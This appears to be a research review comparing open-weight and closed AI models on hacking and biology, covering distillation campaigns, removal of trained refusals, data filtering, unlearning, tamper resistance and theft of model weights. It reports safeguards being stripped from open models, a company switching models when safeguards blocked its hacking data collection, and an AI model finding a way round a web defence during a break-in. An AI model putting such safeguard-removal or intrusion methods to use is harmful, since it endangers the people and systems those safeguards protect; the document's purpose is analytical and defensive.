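| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

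An attacker could make about 71 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though repetition doesn't help with a step that V4-Pro always fails.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was much weaker at hacking than its general test scores suggested. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, asked models to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On a score that gives credit for partial progress, the leading US models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

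On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, so an open model took less than four months to match that first success, though it was still less reliable than models that succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

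Moonshot's next model did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security, including antivirus software on every machine. Kimi and Mythos 5 used the same hacking tools. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Mythos 5 had its safeguards disabled and Kimi ran as Moonshot had released it.

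On the first network, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Kimi succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 came close but failed (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest network, which two newer closed models from OpenAI had already solved.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and with 2 in 10, from 3% to 56%. The result rules out a very large difference between the models, but either one could still be moderately better.

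Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a lag of about five months. The lag is a little over four months if counted to 24 October, when Moonshot began offering the model through its own service. The November date matters more for misuse, because until then Moonshot could have blocked users. AISI published its comparison on 8 December, about a month after the weights came out. Defenders who wait for an official test before acting will lose part of the time that the lag gives them.

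### Why other tests give other answers

Epoch AI has the broadest recent estimate, which combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months. This test is lenient towards open models because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

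The same index had shown an average lag of three months from 2023 to October 2025, so the general gap had widened slightly, while AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed. A single model's lag can also differ between hacking and overall ability. The US institute, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 about equal to a six-month-old model overall and to a four-month-old one at hacking, whereas Kimi K3 was further behind at hacking than overall.

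Other researchers have used different tests, some of them narrower. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index made up only of hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning based on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions that developers can't see.

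| Test | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5, to the release of weights |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
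| yaroslavvb, general index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | Open models as a group | About 7 |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | Open models as a group | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | Open models as a group | 8–10 |

The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI thinks the developers of open models may tune them more heavily to do well on published questions. Private tests, such as AISI's own tasks, are therefore a better guide than public leaderboards to how a model will handle an unfamiliar network.

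Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so using one set of tests to track the gap over several years is a mistake. For instance, once the best closed models score nearly 100% on a test, they have little room to improve, and open models will seem to catch up even if the real gap is growing.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how far ahead the best closed model is. When yaroslavvb collected the data in June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the general index, the same as a GPT model 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 scored 60. To predict when today's best abilities will be downloadable, a defender has to assume that open developers will gain those nine points as fast as they gained earlier ones.

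The effort testers put into each model can matter more than the lag itself. In the time-horizon study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers re-ran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Time horizons for hacking had been doubling every 5.7 months, so this increase was equivalent to about ten months of progress. Giving the extra tokens only to the closed model could therefore nearly triple the apparent lag, while giving them only to GLM-5 could make it look more advanced than the frontier if it gained as much from them.

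Estimates of the lag can also differ for the same model. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, when Mythos Preview was four months old. Barry's lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both could be right, because Fasano and colleagues looked at one skill, building complete exploits, while an index averages over several.

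There is much less evidence for biology. The SaferAI evaluation reported by The Next Web put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking. Those two closed models were only about two months old when GLM-5.2 came out. The result suggests that open models don't lag much further in biology than in hacking. But the evaluation measures what a model can answer, and the 2025 laboratory trial showed that such answers may help a beginner very little.

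### Shared research and cheaper training

A company that follows others has an easier job than the leader because it knows the goal is possible and can often read how someone else reached a similar one. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. DeepSeek published its training method along with the weights, so other developers could copy the method.

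Training also takes less computation as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about a fifth of the computation used to train the original GPT-4, and it scored about 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5, which was almost six months older, and took less than a tenth of the estimated computation to train. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and none of these figures includes the computation used in failed experiments, but they still show how a company with far fewer chips can match the previous year's best models.

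Chinese developers have fewer chips than American ones. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the US about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. The article also reports that Chinese laboratories get around the shortage by renting computers abroad and, according to a senior US official, using smuggled Nvidia chips.

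### Distillation

Distillation saves a follower some of the remaining work. Answers are most valuable to copy when they include the stronger model's reasoning, the step-by-step working it does before it replies. Anthropic gives users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to prevent copying. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission since February and said several had found ways to extract the full reasoning.

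| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |
| SenseTime | Not stated | No count; it bought other people's transcripts from data vendors |
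| MiniMax | Not stated | No count; it ran a resale service through a shell company |

Alibaba's total alone is more than nine times the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic had reported for three companies together in February.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is true, a test run through a developer's own service may partly measure another company's model. AISI avoided this problem in its July study by running the open models through other hosts.

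Z.AI also worked specifically on GLM-5.3's hacking skills before releasing it. Anthropic says Z.AI staff turned public records of software flaws into practice puzzles, collected solutions from another US company's best model, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. They had first tried Claude Fable but stopped because its safeguards against hacking spoiled the results. Fable's strong safeguards therefore did little to stop Z.AI while older or less protected models remained available.

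DeepSeek has answered an earlier accusation of this kind. During the journal Nature's review of the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though its training data from the web would have included some text written by AI. Their answer doesn't cover the 2026 campaigns. Another common reply is that American companies trained their own models on other people's work, taken from the internet without permission. Just Security, which favours sanctions, treats this as a serious objection. It could make the complaint unfair, but it isn't evidence that the copying didn't happen.

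The strongest evidence that the campaigns happened is Anthropic's account data, which outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts against their models, but they also compete with the accused companies. Anthropic says that Alibaba used reasoning from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Epoch AI's database dates the first Qwen 3.5 models to mid-February, only eleven days after Opus 4.6 came out, so the claim makes more sense for the later models.

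Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation shortened the lag. Just Security concedes that the gain from any one campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside". Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can improve a model considerably with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. A large effect is therefore plausible, but measuring it directly would require training the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without.

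The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would be trained on few examples of exploit writing and could be weak at it while doing well elsewhere. Anthropic's experiments are evidence against this explanation, since distilled models gained dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when the copied exchanges hardly mentioned those subjects. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success three months later doesn't show whether the explanation is right. AISI tested it on whole networks, not on the browser flaws on which Kimi K3 had failed, and Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot gave it much more training by trial and error and then deliberately weakened its exploit writing.

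### If the strongest models stay private

Nearly all of these measurements start from the date a closed developer released a model or let testers see it. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because leading companies don't always release their best models. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google held models back, so the gap between the best existing model and the best downloadable one is probably larger than the published figures.

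The gap could grow further if companies use private models to speed up their own research, and nobody can distil a model they can't access. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on AISI's networks within five months, even though the general public never had access to Mythos 5 and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil it by September. Moonshot may have learned from other companies' public models, or caught up mostly through its own work. Keeping a model from the public seems to delay imitators less than you would expect if they relied on distilling it.

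A longer lag helps defenders only if they can use the closed model in the meantime. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, keeps it in-house until May, and an open model matches it in October. The lag is nine months, but defenders outside the company had five months to use the model. If the company never shares it, the open model may be the first model this capable that a hospital's security team can use, and attackers will get it on the same day. According to Martin, the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of December 2026 in 2027.

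### Who can run the weights

Many people who can download the largest open models don't have the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Maier, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about the same size. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the files take up 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take more than 40 cards. The model uses only some of its weights for each token, which saves computation, but the machine still needs quick access to all of them.

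Most people will therefore pay a company to run such a model for them. Run this way, AISI's successful attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost an average of about $42 each. Only three in ten attempts succeeded on the first network, so if failures cost as much as successes, an attacker would spend about $140 per break-in. Harder work costs more. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users, and the model produced a working attack for about $1,000 of computing.

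These sums are trivial for a criminal gang, but an attacker who uses a hosting company gives up some secrecy, because the host can log requests and close the account. To avoid that, the attacker has to rent or buy enough servers to run the whole model privately, which is easy for states and well-funded gangs but may be hard for a lone extremist.

Smaller models eventually remove this obstacle. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, someone with a gaming computer could run a model with abilities like those of Mythos 5 by about mid-2027, roughly seven months after people with access to large servers. However, the finding comes from general benchmarks, and small models may do worse on long attacks than on short questions.

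Hardware costs limit defenders too. A hospital that wants to keep its data on site needs the same servers as an attacker who wants to hide, but the hospital needs them all year, while the attacker can rent them for a week.

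## Can safeguards survive publication?

Once someone has downloaded a model and has the hardware to run it, the developer's filters and bans no longer apply. The only protection left is what the developer built into the weights. Most developers rely on training models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers are also trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of models during training, to remove it afterwards, and to make models hard to retrain for harmful purposes.

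### Why trained refusals are weak

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text and acquires most of its knowledge, including knowledge the developer may not want it to have. During post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. Post-training mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge, so a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus has usually kept everything it learned about the virus.

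*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) concludes from earlier research that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it in pretraining. Refusals proved easier to remove when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss. It produced a copy that refused almost no unsafe requests and was still as good as the original at difficult science questions. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers there and at FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 leading open-weight models they tested.

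### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can search the training data for dangerous material and delete it before pretraining, so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text without documents relevant to biological threats.

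The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a small AI model to check whether each flagged document was really a concern. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to threats. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped items that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version that didn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was unaffected.

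The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences in the study withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid the post-training defences. Resistance to ordinary training is an advantage because most people who customise a model don't want to weaken its safeguards.

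*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap, but think that finding good text may be the main obstacle. Experts had spent more than $200,000 making the harmless datasets and tests used in the study, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much harder, and only one group has to succeed in reversing the filter.

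For specialised biology models, the data left out of training is easy to find. Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences and help scientists design new proteins, and their developers usually publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained such models without viral proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at other tasks, and the largest models lost the most. But the missing sequences are in a public database, and training on them restored almost all of the lost performance for about $80 at most. The filter's effect was also uneven, and on one measure most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, the retroviruses.

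Rathi and Radford found that removing individual words and phrases from training data works better than removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model filtered this way, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The model trained without the words and phrases could still recognize medical questions, and after refusal training it declined them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, so developers can use filtering and refusal training together.

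Reducing the amount of dangerous material in training data may achieve little if enough remains. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that success depends on how the filtering is done. They can't say which details matter, because developers rarely disclose how much they removed or how.

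### What filtering can't prevent

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they could read the summary. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this. But none of the defences in the study held when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the text.

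It isn't clear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But experts search more effectively than novices because they know what to look for. Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, which would put a model without the relevant knowledge at a disadvantage even with the whole web available. They know of no test of this on large models.

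Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking. A biology filter can target a fairly small set of specialised documents, and a model trained without them can still write good emails. But the knowledge needed to break into a computer is largely the knowledge needed to program, repair or defend one. Removing all of it would ruin the model as a programming tool, and removing only explicit hacking guides would leave most of the skill in place. Casper and colleagues list such intertwined abilities among the unsolved problems. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit writing, but the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in the UK's network tests.

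Filtering also doesn't reliably stop bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents but can become abusive without seeing any particular document. They also suggest that a model may need to have seen abuse to recognise it.

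### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to remove before an expensive training run, whereas unlearning would let the developer correct a finished model. A common unlearning method trains the model so that its internal signals become meaningless when it processes text about the unwanted subject but stay the same for other subjects.

Unlearning can make a model answer as if it lacks knowledge that it still has. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took models that had learned unwanted material and trained them to imitate a model that had never seen it. Even under these ideal conditions, a little further training brought the unwanted ability back.

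Lee and colleagues got much better results by using a model that had been through unlearning as the teacher for a new model that started with random weights. The student learned the wanted abilities from the teacher's answers, but mostly did not learn the unwanted ones. This takes far more computing than ordinary unlearning, although developers who already distil their models could add unlearning with little extra computing. The evidence comes from models with at most 500 million weights, thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

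Another approach is to gather the dangerous knowledge in one part of a model and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that does this during pretraining. The removal withstood further training better than ordinary unlearning did, and the method worked well even when some documents were mislabelled, but it made training less efficient. It could also produce two versions of a model, one for vetted scientists that has the dangerous ability and one for publication that lacks it.

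Doing the same to a finished model is harder. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), researchers tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of models that had already learned it. Deleting those parts left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score on a hazardous-biology test, which a separate clean-up had to remove. That clean-up may be as easy to reverse as other changes made after training.

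### Training for tamper resistance

Some methods prepare a model to resist tampering. A developer might repeatedly simulate attacks during training and reward the model for staying safe, or shape the weights so that harmful training has little effect. Casper and colleagues find a large gap between the resistance that inventors report and what other researchers find. Inventors often describe models that resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attacked the models, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

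This record is a reason for caution about *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which reports one of the most impressive recent results. In all six combinations of model and dataset, hostile training did not make the protected models more likely to comply with harmful requests. But the defence depends on a cut-off that the researchers set before release and kept fixed throughout the test. Someone with the weights has no reason to keep it fixed, so the result needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

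In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the defence into pretraining. They filtered out medical documents, then interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured resistance by how much medical text each finished model had to be trained on before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

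| Defence | Text needed, model with 113 million weights | Text needed, model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Filtering words and phrases | 160,000 tokens | 230,000 tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 tokens | 2,090,000 tokens |

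At the larger model size, suppression made the filter about 20 times harder to undo, and its advantage grew with each increase in size. It also damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related useful subject, less than unlearning or word-level filtering did. If the trend continued up to the largest models, suppression could become a serious obstacle to undoing the filter.

For now, the obstacle to an attacker is small. Two million tokens is 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and by a standard estimate one leading AI chip could process that much in less than a minute. Glarou and Jaggi tested only medicine, and when they continued the attack, the suppressed models ended up no worse at medical questions than models with word-level filtering.

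Filtering looks far weaker in the table, where 100,000 tokens were enough to undo it, than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it took hundreds of millions. But the two experiments used different subjects, filters and measures of success, and predicting medical prose is easier than answering specialised questions. A developer therefore can't assume that a figure from either study will apply to its own model.

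### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and ask what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company played the role of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI removed the model's refusals, then trained one version, with web access, to be as good as possible at biology and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

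OpenAI compared both versions with o3, then one of its strongest closed models. The company had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on the other three | Generally the best, but often by little; clearly ahead on one test |
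| SecureBio's four biology tests | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 |
| Hacking competitions | No better | No comparison |
| Five practice networks | Neither completed any without hints | No comparison |

Extra training made the model considerably better at biology, partly because it no longer refused requests, but hardly any better at hacking. The version trained for hacking failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. This fits the view that hacking ability depends on general competence. An attacker may gain little from specialised training today but much more from the next general-purpose model.

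According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already did about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) judge the "net new harm" from the release to be limited in the ICLR conference version of their paper.

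The 2025 laboratory trial somewhat supports this judgement, because beginners who used models including o3 did not benefit significantly. A model about as good as o3 therefore probably wouldn't have turned many beginners into capable biologists, though the trial provides little evidence about trained people.

### Who sets the bar, and how it moves

OpenAI wrote the definition of "High", chose most of the tests, and had its own staff decide whether the model passed, though SecureBio ran some of the tests and METR and others commented on the work. In Transformer, three researchers from the Centre for Future Generations object that the decision rested on internal rules and had no external oversight. OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing the model and an interest in avoiding a scandal, so an outside judge would have made the result more credible whether the model passed or failed.

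The test may have missed part of the danger because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, used fairly simple tools, and didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also gave the rival open-weight models no hostile training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The baseline for this comparison also shifts as models improve, so many small increases in risk can add up. Wallace and colleagues raise this concern and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. The "High" threshold is meant to be a fixed limit, but it applies only to companies that adopt it, and OpenAI can change it.

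OpenAI treated a closed model, ChatGPT agent, as "High" for biology in July 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss. If open-weight models were three to ten months behind in biology, as they are on most other tests, they reached that level between October 2025 and May 2026. A developer running OpenAI's test today would compare its model with far more capable rivals than OpenAI did. The developer could truthfully report that its release added little, even if the model would have failed the fixed test.

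Still, OpenAI did more than its competitors by testing gpt-oss under hostile training before release. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported doing this. People have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals, so it was sensible to test the model in that condition.

### Problems still to solve

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems. One is that nobody can predict which training data will produce which abilities. A model might work out something dangerous by combining harmless documents, which even a perfect filter would let through. Filters also have to work in many languages and on images and video. Larger models may learn more from each example, so a handful of missed documents could matter more as models grow.

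Testing methods are immature too. Researchers have mainly studied further training, but a defence that holds against it may fail against other ways of altering a model. Small changes in how testers set up an attack can change the result. Without a common standard, developers may design safeguards that pass a familiar test but fail in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the management of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest" for countries, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

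Some researchers would avoid the problem by releasing a model without giving users a complete, usable copy. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers, tie the model to particular chips, or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help. With each option, users lose some of the privacy and independence they want from open weights. None is ready for the largest models. Attackers might reconstruct the withheld layers, and current encryption methods work only for models with tens of millions of weights at most.

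For models with no such restrictions, researchers could test whether the shortage of suitable text protects a filtered model. They could give an independent team a fixed budget and a model whose training data excluded a harmless specialised subject, withhold the deleted documents, and record how long the team takes to restore the model's ability in that subject. If it takes a few days, developers should treat filtering as protection mainly against casual misuse. If skilled teams fail after months, filtering could justify publishing some models that would otherwise be too dangerous.

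## Can weights be kept from thieves?

Developers of closed models rely on filters, monitoring and bans to prevent misuse, and a thief who copies the weights escapes all three. Preventing theft depends on who can access the files, what they can do with them, and whether anyone would notice a copy being taken. The measures that stop most criminals are well known, but stopping the most capable states is much harder. In 2024 the research organisation RAND concluded that no AI company could yet stop them.

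### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, and RAND found evidence that the vast majority had worked against real systems.

An attacker can exploit a software flaw, trick someone into giving up a password, or find a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. They can also bribe or blackmail an employee, get an accomplice hired, or tamper with hardware before the company buys it. A well-equipped state can pick up signals that leak from a computer's electronics, but anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of the computer it is connected to. RAND's list of methods also includes distillation, which imitates a model without copying its weights.

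Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defines a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
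| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Regular software updates, a second proof of identity at login, and access only for people who need it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive use, and security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can use the weights, software that makes copying them hard, a programme against insider threats, and two independent layers of defence |
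| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, encryption of the weights even while the model runs, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks except where the model serves customers, supervised access for everyone, and eight independent layers |

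RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop its attackers, whereas it describes systems at the lower levels as "likely" able to stop theirs.

Adding layers of security helps a great deal if the layers are independent. An attacker with a 50% chance of getting past each layer would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6%, and eight layers 0.4%. But if the same password or the same administrator controls several layers, an attacker who gets past one may get past all of them.

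RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a company must cut the number to the low tens to protect the weights, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

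### What has leaked, and what intruders have reached

According to RAND, leading AI models have leaked irreversibly at least once and arguably twice. The first was LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023, offering the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the complete weights for the whole family of models on a file-sharing network. The largest had 65 billion parameters.

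The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face that came close to GPT-4 on some tests. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed the model was Mistral's. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The files were a compressed copy of an older model, which may be why RAND counts this case only as arguable.

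In the Mistral case, and apparently in Meta's, the leak came from someone outside the company who was entitled to have the weights. A developer that gives copies to researchers, customers or partners depends on every one of them to keep the weights secure.

Several other incidents at AI companies exposed secrets but, as far as anyone has disclosed, no weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a staff discussion forum, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees and board, but not the public.

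Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took much more. From 2022 to 2023, Ding copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. A US jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had legitimate access to the files, so defences against outside hackers would have done little to stop the theft. RAND's recommendations first include a programme against insider threats at SL3.

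Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that a criminal group offered about 450 of Mistral's source code repositories for sale after an attack on tools the company's programmers use. A related attack reached OpenAI.

The most revealing case is a break-in at OpenAI by three researchers from Hacktron, a security startup. According to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), they began on 23 July 2026 and disclosed it in September. Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026) explains that OpenAI's public forum ran on another company's software, which still used an old version of an image-processing tool with a known flaw that the tool's developers had fixed about a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 helped the researchers write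 an attack, but one of the forum's defences blocked it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly found a way round that defence.

The forum held nothing of great value, but it shared a login system with OpenAI's sensitive internal systems, and that login system also had a weakness. The researchers exploited that weakness to take over several employees' accounts and reach a private code repository. The operation took less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets".

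The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers proposed a harmless change to the code to prove they had access, and then stopped. OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after they reported it and paid them $6,500. OpenAI does not seem to have arranged the test, since the researchers first contacted the company about three hours after breaking into the forum.

RAND lists both weaknesses, one as software without the latest updates and the other as a badly configured system. Its lowest security levels already include prompt updates and checks on suppliers. The shared login is also an example of security layers that aren't independent. The break-in shows that three people with a commercial AI model could get far inside a leading developer in three days. It doesn't show that they could have taken weights, which OpenAI may protect much better than its code.

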